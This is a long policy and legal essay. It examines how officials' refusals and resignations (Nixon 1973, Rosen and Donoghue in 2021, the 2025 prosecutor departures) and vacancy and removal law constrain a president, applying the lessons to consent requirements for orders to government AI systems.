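If the purpose of the check was to keep Cox in office, it failed within hours. Two refusals delayed Nixon for part of an afternoon, and Bork became acting attorney general without a Senate vote. Neither the regulation nor Richardson's promises prevented the dismissal, and a court ruled it illegal only 25 days later. This reading is right if a consent requirement is judged by whether it stops the order.

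The other reading judges the refusals by what followed. A newsletter from Speakola, a website that collects speeches, says they led "more or less directly" to Nixon's resignation. The case for this is good. Nixon wanted to end the pursuit of his tapes but ended up facing a better-protected prosecutor who won more of them, though the refusals were not the only cause.

A free press had to inform the public quickly. Cox had explained the dispute at a live televised press conference a few hours earlier, and reporters were waiting outside the Justice Department when Ruckelshaus left. The White House then tried, without much success, to discredit Richardson with stories about his drinking and ambitions. An attorney general who refused a classified order about an AI system could not hold a press conference like Cox's, and might break the law by explaining the resignation.

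Congress also had to be willing to act. Democrats controlled both chambers and could start an impeachment inquiry or hold up the confirmation of Richardson's successor. Saxbe, the nominee, testified that he had accepted only on condition that Jaworski's investigation stayed independent. A president whose party controlled Congress might have faced little more than complaints. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force credited much of its survival to the Senate's televised hearings that summer, which had built public support for the investigation before Nixon attacked it.

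It is harder to show that the refusals caused the outcry. NBC's pollsters asked about Cox's dismissal, which might have been nearly as unpopular if Richardson had signed the letter. The departures of two respected Republicans surely made it harder for Nixon to present the matter as a partisan quarrel, but we cannot tell from the polls how much of the outcry was due to them and how much to Cox's press conference or the FBI agents at the office doors.

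Finally, the damage had to be repairable. Another prosecutor could pick up Cox's work because his staff, his files and most of the tapes were still there. If an AI system had spent the same two weeks searching Americans' messages, a later reversal could have stopped further searches, but the people who had read the results would still know what was in them.

The second reading better explains Nixon's fall, but it describes a punishment that came after the order had taken effect. Singh relies on the prospect of such a punishment to restrain a president, yet it did not deter Nixon. His advisers had underestimated the reaction. Ruckelshaus had been sure that Nixon would never go through with the order, and later decided that he had misjudged how desperate the president was. The tapes contained evidence against Nixon, so public anger must have seemed the smaller danger.

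## The Justice Department resignation threat of January 2021

On 3 January 2021, President Trump nearly replaced the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with a subordinate who wanted the Justice Department to cast doubt on the 2020 election. He dropped the plan that evening, after senior lawyers told him that they and most of the department's leaders would resign if he went ahead. Unlike Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had refused Nixon one after the other, Rosen's colleagues warned Trump together, before he acted.

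The published accounts agree on most of the events but not on their meaning. In October 2021 the Senate Judiciary Committee's Democratic majority released a staff report, *Subverting Justice*. The Republican minority issued a rival report the same day, based on the same three interviews. A House select committee heard sworn testimony in 2022, and a disciplinary board in Washington later made findings about the whole week.

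### Pressure on Rosen and Donoghue

Attorney General William Barr said publicly on 1 December 2020 that the department had found no fraud large enough to change the result. He resigned that month. Rosen, his deputy, became acting attorney general on 24 December, and Richard Donoghue took over the deputy's duties.

Rosen testified that Trump then spoke to him virtually every day. *Point #2* (Gluck, Sewell and Wittes, 2022), a summary of the House evidence, reports that Trump asked about a special counsel, a lawsuit in the Supreme Court and a public statement, and that the department declined each request. In a 90-minute call on 27 December, Donoghue told Trump that dozens of investigations had not supported the main allegations. Trump replied that he did not expect the department to change the outcome. He asked it to "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and Republican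 congressmen.

Trump also said on the call that people wanted him to promote Jeffrey Clark. The Senate had confirmed Clark to run the department's environmental division, and he was acting head of its Civil Division. He had played no part in the election investigations. Five days earlier he had visited the White House with a Republican congressman, Scott Perry, despite a policy that limits such contacts to the department's most senior officials. Donoghue, who claimed no right to stay in his own job, answered that the president should have the leaders he wanted but that new leaders would not change the facts.

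### The letter to Georgia

The next afternoon Clark emailed Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's governor and legislative leaders, with signature lines for all three men. According to the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility's *Report and Recommendation of the Board on Professional Responsibility* (2025), the draft said the department had "identified significant concerns that may have impacted the outcome" in several states, including Georgia. It recommended that the legislature hold a special session, investigate and, if necessary, appoint presidential electors itself. Georgia's governor had already certified the electors for Joe Biden. Clark called the letter a "Proof of Concept" and proposed similar ones for other states.

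Donoghue replied just over an hour later that there was "no chance" he would sign the letter. The department had found some misconduct, but nothing on that scale, and he did not think it was the department's role to advise a state on how to choose electors. He later testified that the letter might have "spiraled us into a constitutional crisis", according to a CNN (2022) transcript.

Rosen tried to change Clark's mind with evidence. He let Clark receive a classified briefing on foreign interference and gave him the mobile number of BJay Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta, whose office had investigated the best-known Georgia allegation. Clark attended the briefing, which described no tampering with ballots or data, but never called Pak.

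On 2 January Clark told Rosen and Donoghue that Trump had offered him Rosen's job. He said he would turn it down if they signed the letter. They refused again. Clark's proposal suggests that he valued their signatures even though he might soon have been able to sign the letter himself as head of the department.

### How far the change had gone

On Sunday 3 January, Clark told Rosen that he was accepting the job and that the president had moved up the timetable. He asked Rosen to stay on as his deputy, and Rosen said no. Gluck and colleagues report that White House call logs were describing Clark as the acting attorney general by 4:19 p.m. White House staff evidently thought Trump had made the decision, but he was still weighing it that evening.

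In the few hours he had, Rosen arranged to see the president at 6:15 p.m. and made sure that the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, would come and support him. He also invited Steven Engel, who led the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Until that afternoon, only four people in the department, including Rosen, had known about Clark's efforts and the plan to promote him.

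Donoghue then told the heads of the department's divisions what was happening in a conference call. All but one joined, and everyone on the call said they would resign if Clark took over. Donoghue asked John Demers, the head of the National Security Division, to stay anyway because he thought the division's work was too important to abandon. Officials who oversee a military or intelligence AI system would face the same argument for staying, and a president could exploit it.

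The warning reached Trump in time only because Clark had told Rosen about the planned appointment. If Trump had signed it first, Rosen would have had no meeting to prepare for, and his colleagues would have been reacting to a change Trump had already made.

### The Oval Office meeting

Eight people took part in the meeting. Trump and Clark met with Rosen, Donoghue and Engel from the department and with three White House lawyers: Cipollone, his deputy Patrick Philbin and the presidential adviser Eric Herschmann. Everyone except Trump and Clark opposed the promotion and the letter. The disciplinary board found that the meeting lasted about two and a half hours, while Michigan Public (2021) reported three hours.

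Trump began by telling Rosen that Rosen would do nothing, while Clark at least might act. Rosen agreed, saying he would not let the department try to overturn the election because the facts and the Constitution did not allow it. Clark promised that investigations would uncover widespread fraud within days. In WKNO's *Here's every word from the fifth Jan. 6 committee hearing*, Donoghue recalled telling Clark that Clark was an environmental lawyer and should go back to his office until there was an oil spill. Cipollone called the letter a "murder-suicide pact".

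Eventually Trump asked what he had to lose by giving Clark a try. Donoghue said he would resign at once, and Engel, Cipollone and Philbin said they would too. Donoghue warned of "hundreds and hundreds" of resignations, including all the division heads and many of the US attorneys, who lead federal prosecutions around the country.

That last figure was a prediction. The firm commitments came from the four men in the room and the division heads on the afternoon call. Some independent evidence suggests that others felt the same way. Claire Murray, another senior department official, wrote that she would "walk" if Trump fired Rosen for refusing to publicly endorse a falsehood, according to text messages obtained by the watchdog group American Oversight. Clark said "so be it" if the department had to suffer some resignations, and he expected enough people to stay.

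### Why Trump relented

In the last 15 minutes, Trump said the change would not be worth "the breakage". Clark pleaded that history was calling, and Trump refused again. *Report details Jeffrey Clark's last-ditch plea to Trump* (Cama and Bravender, 2022) quotes Donoghue as recalling that Trump told Clark everyone else would resign and "The bureaucracy will eat you alive."

Donoghue and Cipollone both thought Engel had made a particular impression. Engel said Clark would be left leading a "graveyard". He also told Trump that nobody would read the letter, and that the public would see only that the president had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks until he found "the environmental guy to sign this thing".

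This argument was powerful because Trump hoped to gain the department's credibility by appointing Clark, and a mass resignation would have destroyed it. Resignations would not defeat the purpose of many orders to a government AI system. If a president told an agency to let the system search Americans' messages, the search would produce the same results even if the attorney general's staff had resigned. A mass resignation is also less of a threat if AI agents can do much of the work of the people who left.

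The meeting apparently did not change the president's beliefs. Cipollone left convinced that Trump would not appoint Clark, but he was not convinced that Trump had accepted the truth about the election. About 90 minutes later, Trump called Donoghue about a truck supposedly full of shredded ballots. Trump had asked whether Donoghue would fire Clark, and Donoghue had said that only the president could, but Trump left Clark in his post.

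### The Republican reading and Clark's account

The Senate Judiciary Committee minority staff's *In Their Own Words* (2021) describes Trump at the same meeting as a president taking advice. He listened for more than two hours, twice declined to fire Rosen and twice declined to send the letter. Clark had told Rosen that the letter contained his own ideas, not the president's. Rosen testified that Trump's decisions were within his authority, and Donoghue testified that the president's complaints had "no impact" on the department's investigations. The minority also objected that Democrats had published their conclusions after only three interviews.

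These points are accurate, but Rosen and Donoghue had been giving Trump the same advice for more than a week, and he had still offered Clark the job. The threat to resign was the main new information on 3 January. According to Fox News, the minority's own report cites supporting testimony from Donoghue, who said Trump had not fully understood how serious his advisers' concerns were until that meeting, when he learned that they were prepared to resign. Consultation had slowed Trump down, but he gave up the plan only when his advisers made clear that they would resign if he went ahead.

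Clark has never given investigators a full account. He invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 100 times before the House committee, whose inquiry he called exclusively political. His lawyer said Clark had no connection to the attack on the Capitol. Accounts of his reasons come mainly from the people who argued with him. Philbin testified that Clark believed there was a real crisis and that he had a duty to act, and called him "100 percent sincere". Philbin also recalled warning him that keeping Trump in office would cause riots in every major city. Clark replied that this was what the Insurrection Act was for. That law lets a president use troops to restore order.

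Clark's sincerity makes the episode more worrying for anyone designing a consent requirement. A president looking for a replacement needs only one qualified official who honestly believes what everyone else in the department has rejected, and that official need not be corrupt.

### What was different from 1973

Nixon had needed a signature from someone with the attorney general's powers, but no statute or regulation required Trump to get Rosen's or Donoghue's consent in 2021. Because Clark already held a Senate-confirmed post, Trump could apparently have made him acting attorney general without a new Senate vote, and the officials could only resign in response.

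Rosen's colleagues threatened resignations that would have left Clark with a department unable to function, whereas Richardson and Ruckelshaus had wanted the department to keep working after they left. Trump's own appointees also told him, while he could still change his mind, what would happen.

The short time remaining strengthened the officials' threat to resign. Congress was due to count the electoral votes on 6 January, so Clark had three days to send his letters and produce the evidence he had promised, and no time to find new division heads. The same threat would be weaker against a president with three years left in office, who could fill the vacancies and carry on.

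The officials also had relatively little to lose by resigning. The administration would end on 20 January, so they would have given up 17 days of work, although they risked the anger of their party. A threat to resign is harder to make, and perhaps harder to believe, when resigning means abandoning a career or a department for years.

Rosen and Donoghue were both acting officials. Barring acting officials from giving consent, as Jonas and McWhorter propose for nuclear strikes, is a sensible precaution, but an acting official can still refuse. The greater danger is that the president can choose another acting official after one refuses.

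### The US attorney in Atlanta

Events that same week show what could happen to an official without that collective protection. Trump regarded Pak as a "never-Trumper" and thought he was doing too little about fraud in Georgia. Jalonick, Tucker and Long (2021) write in *Senate report details Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election* that Pak had planned to stay until Inauguration Day but left weeks early because of the pressure. The minority staff stress that Trump never fired him, but for a check that depends on who holds the office, pressuring an official to leave has much the same effect as firing him.

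Bobby Christine, the US attorney for southern Georgia, took over Pak's office on the president's orders on 4 January, the day after the Oval Office meeting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's majority, Trump bypassed the usual line of succession to appoint him. Law & Crime reported that Donoghue agreed Trump had said something to the effect that Christine would "do something about it".

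None of these accounts mentions a threat to resign over Pak. He held one of more than 90 similar posts, and Trump had a replacement ready whose appointment would not obviously wreck the office. A president who needs several officials' consent would do better to remove them one at a time, before a dispute, than to confront them all at once.

But a president who chooses a replacement quickly can still misjudge what that person will do, and Christine did not give Trump what he wanted. Christine brought in extra staff to work on election cases, and Pak himself described him as ethical and capable. No finding of decisive fraud followed, and Christine resigned within a month.

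### What happened to Clark

Trump pardoned Clark in November 2025, along with dozens of other people involved in the effort to overturn the election. The pardon covers only federal crimes, but that same month a new Georgia prosecutor dropped the state charges brought against Clark in 2023. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president is absolutely immune from criminal prosecution over discussions with Justice Department officials, including Trump's threat to replace Rosen.

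Clark's remaining risk is losing his law licence. A hearing committee found that he had attempted to make a recklessly false statement and recommended a two-year suspension. In July 2025 the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility found the attempt intentional, because Rosen and Donoghue had told Clark that the department had made no such finding and he had kept pressing them to say it had. A majority of the board recommended disbarment, while two members preferred a three-year suspension. Clark was by then working for Trump again, leading the administration's review of regulations, according to E&E News' *Trump regulatory czar Jeffrey Clark should be disbarred*.

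The department, whose leaders had resisted Clark, now defends him, and in May 2026 it sued to stop the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that local authorities are punishing a federal lawyer for an unsent draft that reflected his sincere views, and that this will deter other lawyers from giving candid advice. That concern is reasonable, since officials must be able to propose things their superiors reject. The board answers that the charge concerned a false statement about what the department had found, not Clark's opinion of the election. Attorneys general from 20 states oppose the suit, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*.

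The D.C. Court of Appeals, which makes the final decision, had not ruled when the Washington Examiner published *Jeff Clark's yearslong disbarment fight tests reach of DC Bar*. In November 2026 the Justice Department lost a related argument when a federal judge sent the disciplinary case of another former official, Ed Martin, back to the local board. Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026) notes that the ruling settles only where that case will be heard.

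The outcome matters for any rule that requires the attorney general to certify an order. A president can promise a replacement a job and a pardon, but does not control the local bar. If the department wins, a lawyer deciding whether to sign a false certificate will have less to fear from the bar. The threat of bar discipline does not deter concurring officials who are not lawyers, because they have no licence to lose.

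## Prosecutors who refused and were replaced in 2025

The threat of mass resignations stopped President Trump in January 2021, but actual resignations did not stop him in 2025, at the start of his second term. In February, Justice Department lawyers refused to drop a corruption case against the mayor of New York. In September, a US attorney left under pressure to charge two of Trump's adversaries. Both times, the administration found someone within a week who would do as it asked.

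### The order to drop the case against Eric Adams

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Mayor Eric Adams in September 2024 with bribery, fraud and soliciting illegal foreign campaign donations. Adams pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a trial for April 2025.

On 10 February 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, sent the Manhattan office a memo telling it to dismiss the charges against Adams. He argued that the timing of the case and the former US attorney's public conduct had tainted it, and that the prosecution was distracting Adams from dealing with illegal immigration and violent crime. Bove wrote that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let prosecutors bring the charges again, and he promised a review after the mayoral election in November.

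Danielle Sassoon, a former clerk to Justice Antonin Scalia, had been acting U.S. attorney in Manhattan for three weeks. On February 12, 2025, she wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi, refusing to file a motion to dismiss the charges against Mayor Eric Adams and offering to resign. She said Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dismissing the charges. The lawyers denied it.

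On Thursday Bove accepted Sassoon's resignation, put two of her prosecutors on leave and moved the case to the Public Integrity Section in Washington, which specialises in corruption cases. The section's acting chief and the acting head of the Criminal Division resigned, and then three more of the section's lawyers did too. On Friday Hagan Scotten, one of the two prosecutors on leave, also resigned. He predicted in his letter that Bove would eventually find a "fool" or a "coward" to file the motion.

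Bove then met the section's remaining lawyers by video and told them to find someone to sign. Edward Sullivan, a veteran of the section, agreed, reportedly to spare his colleagues from dismissal. Sullivan, Bove and a Criminal Division supervisor signed the motion that evening.

Seven lawyers gave up their jobs, which delayed the motion by four days. They had less leverage than the officials who confronted Trump in 2021 because Bove needed only a signature on a short court filing, not the department's credibility. Almost any lawyer in the department could sign it. The administration also had nearly four years left to fill the vacancies.

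### What the judge could do

Federal prosecutors need a court's permission to drop an indictment. Because the prosecution and the defence both wanted the Adams case to end, Judge Dale Ho asked Paul Clement, a solicitor general under President George W. Bush, for an independent view. Clement recommended dismissing the case permanently.

Ho dismissed the case on 2 April 2025, concluding that a judge cannot force the executive branch to prosecute anyone. He dismissed it with prejudice, which barred the department from reviving the charges, because otherwise the mayor's freedom would seem to depend on carrying out the administration's immigration policy. He wrote that "Everything here smacks of a bargain". He found no support for the claim that the Manhattan prosecutors had behaved improperly.

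The refusals did not save the prosecution, but they probably helped end the administration's leverage over the mayor. Sassoon's letter became public the day before the motion reached the court. Without the letter, Ho would have had a request that both sides supported and much less reason to question the reasons for it.

### The administration's defence

Bove replied to Sassoon that she had no authority to overrule the department's leaders, and that she was not upholding the Constitution by disobeying the policy of an elected president. On 5 February, Bondi had warned all the department's lawyers that they could be disciplined or dismissed for refusing to sign a brief or make a good-faith argument for the administration.

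Todd Blanche, once Trump's personal lawyer, became deputy attorney general in March 2025 and later succeeded Bondi. As acting attorney general in 2026, he said the president had a "right" and a "duty" to involve himself in investigations, according to *Written Testimony of Elizabeth G. Oyer Concerning the Nomination of Todd Blanche* (Oyer, 2026). The department bases its legal argument on *Trump v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court counted investigation and prosecution among the president's exclusive powers.

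This defence is strong when the dispute is about priorities. A prosecutor who cares more about corruption than immigration has no right to set policy for a president who campaigned on immigration. The defence is weaker when the lawyer objects that the order itself is improper. Officials must carry out lawful policy, but someone still has to decide whether a particular order is lawful. Sassoon had no legal power to make that decision, because no rule required her agreement to the motion.

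### From Erik Siebert to Lindsey Halligan

Erik Siebert became interim US attorney for the Eastern District of Virginia in January 2025. Trump announced in May that he would nominate Siebert for the permanent post. When Siebert's 120-day appointment ran out, the district's judges unanimously kept him on, according to TribLive.

By September the administration was pressing Siebert to charge James Comey and Letitia James. Comey, who had refused to renew the surveillance programme in 2004, later led the FBI until Trump fired him in 2017. James, the attorney general of New York, had won a civil fraud case against Trump. Siebert reportedly thought the evidence was too weak. He resigned on 19 September, though Trump insisted he had fired him.

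Trump then named both targets in a social media post demanding that Bondi act. She gave Siebert's job to Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide and former personal lawyer to Trump with no experience as a prosecutor (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). Halligan started on 22 September.

Halligan took over shortly before the five-year deadline for charging Comey over his testimony to Congress on 30 September 2020. Career prosecutors had advised against charging him, Law & Crime reported. Halligan went to the grand jury herself and obtained an indictment on 25 September. Two weeks later she obtained another against James, over a mortgage. Both defendants denied wrongdoing. No other prosecutor signed either indictment, as Bloomberg's *Trump Foes Comey, James Dispute Prosecutor’s Authority in Court* reported before the ruling on her appointment.

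### Who may run a US attorney's office

The president nominates the 93 US attorneys and the Senate confirms them. When a post is empty, two statutes allow temporary replacements. An "acting" US attorney serves under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, the general law on acting officials, while an "interim" one serves under Section 546 of Title 28 of the US Code, which covers only US attorneys.

| Route | Who chooses | Who is eligible | How long |
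|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies Reform Act | The first assistant steps in by default; the president may choose someone else | The first assistant, an official the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee with at least 90 days at the agency | Usually 210 days, or 300 around a change of president; longer while a nomination is pending |
| Section 546, first stage | The attorney general | Anyone the Senate has not rejected for the post | 120 days |
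| Section 546, second stage | The district's federal judges | No special requirement | Until someone fills the post permanently |

Under Section 546, the judges "may" appoint someone once the 120 days are over, as Lawfare explains. Congress removed the time limit in 2006 and restored it the next year, after the Bush administration dismissed several US attorneys and raised suspicions of political interference.

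The administration has tried to use one statute to get around the limits of the other. In Nevada, Bondi made Sigal Chattah interim US attorney in April 2025. Shortly before the 120 days ended, Chattah resigned and became the office's first assistant. The department said this entitled her to run the office as acting US attorney. The move kept the judges from choosing a successor, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*.

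When someone holds a post unlawfully, the legal force of their actions depends on which duties they performed. The Vacancies Reform Act is strictest about duties that a statute or regulation gives to one officer alone. If someone who isn't a valid acting official performs such a duty, the action has no legal force, and nobody can approve it afterwards. But few duties at the Justice Department are exclusive, because the attorney general can assign most of them to other people.

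If a law required the consent of "the attorney general" without barring delegation, the attorney general could probably delegate the decision to any willing subordinate. If the law said that only the holder of the office could consent, an invalid replacement's signature would be void. The Department of Justice concedes in *United States v. Jackson* (2026) that someone with delegated powers cannot use those that are exclusive to a vacant office. A valid acting official could still use those exclusive powers.

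### Why the two cases collapsed

Comey and James challenged Halligan's appointment. The question concerned the local judges' own power to appoint, so Judge Cameron Currie came from South Carolina to decide it. On 24 November 2025, she ruled that Halligan "had no lawful authority" to present the indictments (Manes and Lemmie, 2025, *Federal Judge Dismisses Comey and James Indictments*).

The dispute was about when the 120 days start. The department argued that Section 546 does not expressly forbid a second interim appointment, and that Halligan therefore got her own 120 days. Currie held that the attorney general gets one 120-day period for each vacancy, that Siebert had used it up by May, and that only the judges could make an interim appointment after that. On the department's reading, an attorney general could appoint one interim prosecutor after another without ever needing Senate confirmation.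 In 1986 Samuel Alito, then a Justice Department lawyer and now a Supreme Court justice, had also concluded that the attorney general could make only one such appointment.

Currie dismissed both cases because Halligan had obtained the indictments alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) notes that she did not consider whether the charges had merit. She also did not decide whether Trump had brought them out of spite.

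Bondi had tried to save the indictments on 31 October by approving them, declaring Halligan a "special attorney" and backdating the appointment to September. Currie rejected this, writing that if later approval were enough, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" into a grand jury room (quoted in the ABA Journal).

Currie dismissed the cases without prejudice, so in principle the department could bring the charges again. It may be unable to do so against Comey. The time limit for charging him had passed, and Currie suggested in a footnote that a void indictment does not extend it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan’s Invalid Appointment*. The department still had time to recharge James, but two grand juries declined to indict her in December.

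Courts in Nevada took a milder approach, barring Chattah from supervising prosecutions but letting the charges stand because prosecutors with valid appointments had brought them.

### The appeals up to December 2026

The department appealed Currie's ruling. Bondi argued that Halligan's appointment involved at most a "paperwork mistake" that had not harmed the defendants and that she had since corrected (Burnson, 2026, *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*). The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, heard the case on 15 September 2026. Two of the three judges seemed to think the faulty appointment invalidated the indictments, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

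Three other appeals courts have rejected the first-assistant manoeuvre. The Third Circuit did so in a New Jersey case in December 2025, and the Ninth Circuit upheld Chattah's disqualification on 17 August 2026. Four days later, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*, the Second Circuit ruled that the top federal prosecutor in northern New York had been serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed James's office. All three held that only a person who was already first assistant when the vacancy arose can take over automatically, and that the attorney general cannot get around this by delegating all of a US attorney's powers to someone else.

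The department has asked the Supreme Court to reverse the Nevada and New York decisions. It has a respectable argument from past practice, since administrations of both parties have brought in new first assistants after a vacancy arose and treated them as acting officials. Elizabeth Prelogar became acting solicitor general this way under President Biden. The department also warns of chaos at the next change of president, when senior officials and their deputies tend to leave together. The justices were due to discuss the Nevada petition on 4 December 2026, according to the docket in *United States v. Devonte Devon Jackson* (2026).

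Another dispute, over replacements chosen by judges, may matter more. Halligan left in January 2026 as the Virginia judges prepared to replace her, and the administration quickly fired the person they chose. *The Trump Administration’s U.S. Attorney Strategy, Explained*, published by the States United Democracy Center, an advocacy group critical of the administration, describes such dismissals as a standard step in keeping favoured prosecutors in charge. If the president can always fire the judges' choice, the judges cannot give an office an independent leader, though they can leave it without a valid one.

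In October 2026 a federal judge in the western United States ruled that the president cannot unilaterally fire a court-appointed US attorney. The Ninth Circuit heard the government's appeal later that month. Seidel's *Federal Appeals Panel Considers Who Can Fire Top Federal Prosecutors* describes the hearing. The government's lawyer told the judges that a prosecutor's power is so great that the president must "be the one who can be blamed for it". Opposing counsel answered that Congress wants a Senate-confirmed official in charge and that the administration is evading this.

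Some conservatives who want limits on presidential power share the department's unease about judges filling executive posts. Clement, who had advised Ho in the Adams case, called the practice "weird", according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ could soon ask Supreme Court to consider legal battle*.

### How many people have left

Oyer told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026, citing a Financial Times report from May, that the Justice Department had lost more than a quarter of its attorneys. That figure counts all departures, including retirements and moves to other jobs, so it does not show how many attorneys refused an order.

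Oyer is a critic with a personal stake, because Blanche fired Oyer on 7 March 2025, two days after his own confirmation. As the department's pardon attorney, Oyer had declined to recommend restoring the gun rights of the actor Mel Gibson, who had a domestic violence conviction, without further investigation. The department denied that this was the reason for the firing. Gibson got his gun rights back in April.

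Steven Engel warned Trump in 2021 that Jeffrey Clark would be left leading a "graveyard". The Justice Department kept functioning after losing a quarter of its lawyers, though the loss may have made it worse at its job. Oyer cites the website Just Security, which counted at least 90 instances in which judges found that the government had given a court false or misleading information. An administration can tolerate such damage for a long time, so the threat of it is a weak deterrent.

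Career prosecutors have some legal protection against dismissal. The Justice Department may remove them only for reasons that "promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Maurene Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In July 2025, the department fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and James Comey's daughter, by email, citing the president's constitutional powers. She had not refused an order, and says the department punished her for her family ties or perceived politics. The court ruled the firing unlawful in October 2026 (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). Fifteen months is too long if the protection is meant to keep an official in place to refuse an order.

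### Whether the vacancy rules did more than the refusals

The dates suggest that the refusals caused delays of less than a week, while the rules on filling vacancies had a longer effect. Bove got his motion four days after he asked for it, and Halligan indicted Comey six days after Siebert left. Currie's ruling came two months later and has kept the cases against Comey and Letitia James out of court for more than a year.

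But the vacancy rules played no part in the Adams case. After Sassoon resigned in Manhattan, Bove did not have to fill her post because he could move the work to lawyers in Washington. The lasting result, a ban on reviving the charges, came from a judge whose permission the department needed to drop them. A rule about who may hold an office achieves little if people in other offices can do the same work.

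In Virginia, the refusals and the vacancy rule had much more effect together than either would have had alone. If a single career prosecutor had joined Halligan before the grand jury and signed the indictments, the charges might well have survived, as those in Nevada did. Siebert's resistance also used up time. If he had left in July, the department would have had two months to find a properly appointed prosecutor before the deadline for charging Comey.

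A more careful administration could probably have avoided the problem. Trump could have chosen an acting US attorney from hundreds of Senate-confirmed officials and a much larger pool of senior department employees. Bondi could also have made Halligan a special attorney before she went to the grand jury rather than five weeks afterwards. The vacancy rules limit whom a president can choose, but they do not require the replacement to be independent.

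After Currie's ruling, the department charged Comey in a separate case, alleging that he threatened Trump by posting a picture of seashells arranged to read "86-47". That case was continuing in September 2026.

Comey and James were able to challenge Halligan's appointment because they knew about the charges and could object to a judge. If an improperly appointed official approved a secret AI search of Americans' messages, the people affected might never find out.

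## Trump v. Slaughter and what Congress may still require

Congress could make it easier for an official to refuse a president's order by protecting the official's job or by making the official's agreement a legal condition of the order. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court largely barred Congress from protecting the senior officials who run federal agencies from dismissal. It did not decide whether Congress can require the agreement of an official whom the president may dismiss.

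### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair competition and deceptive business practices. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to one party. They serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Trump nominated Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025, during her second term, he fired her and the commission's other Democrat. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct.

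A federal judge ordered Slaughter reinstated, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the same protection at the same agency. The justices put the judge's order on hold, took the case before the appeals court ruled, and decided 6–3 for Trump.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do that alone, so Congress creates officers. Roberts reasoned that these officers use the president's power, not their own, so they must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can dismiss them at will. Voters then know whom to blame for anything the executive branch does. The Senate may reject a nominee, Roberts wrote, but Congress may not "saddle"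 a president "with those with whom he cannot work".

The majority found support in the First Congress. When it created the first departments in 1789, it dropped wording that would have appeared to grant the president a power of dismissal, because the members who prevailed thought the Constitution already gave it. The Court confirmed that view in *Myers* in 1926. In 1935, the Court had upheld the FTC's protection from dismissal by describing the agency as having no executive power and as aiding Congress and the courts. Roberts answered that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for large penalties, which is all executive work. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

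Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She noted that the Constitution's only explicit provision on removing officials concerns impeachment. She argued that the debate of 1789 settled whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, but left open whether Congress could limit the president's reasons for one. Congress had been creating commissions with such limits since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She also cited scholars who broadly favour presidential power but read the 1789 debate as she does. Their agreement makes the majority's history look weaker than its confident tone suggests, but any consent requirement would come before the same six justices who formed that majority.

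### Why the Federal Reserve exception probably would not cover an AI agency

On the same day, however, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Trump in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 he had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. The Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether he had good cause to fire her.

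The Court also held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal at will. Roberts traced this to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely outside presidential control. The founders had seen that even suspected political manipulation could ruin a currency. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

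In *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that other agencies may need a comparable precedent from the founding era. An AI agency has no obvious precedent of that kind. Its supporters could argue that people must be able to trust that a powerful AI system, like money, is free of political manipulation. But the need for independence did not protect other agencies. Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power, among the bodies that will probably come under full presidential control. If its members cannot keep their protection from removal, officials who oversee searches of Americans' messages or the use of weapons are unlikely to get it.

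Congress could not safely rely on Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by giving them a vote on AI, either. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institution, treats as unsettled both whether the exception covers the central bank's work outside monetary policy and how long it will last. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

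The cases also differed in whether the official stayed in office during the lawsuit. A court ordered within weeks that Cook keep her seat, while Slaughter spent most of her case out of office despite winning in the lower courts. Removal protection is useful to a concurring official only if judges keep the official in the post while the case is pending, since a replacement could otherwise approve the order long before a ruling.

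### What the Court left open

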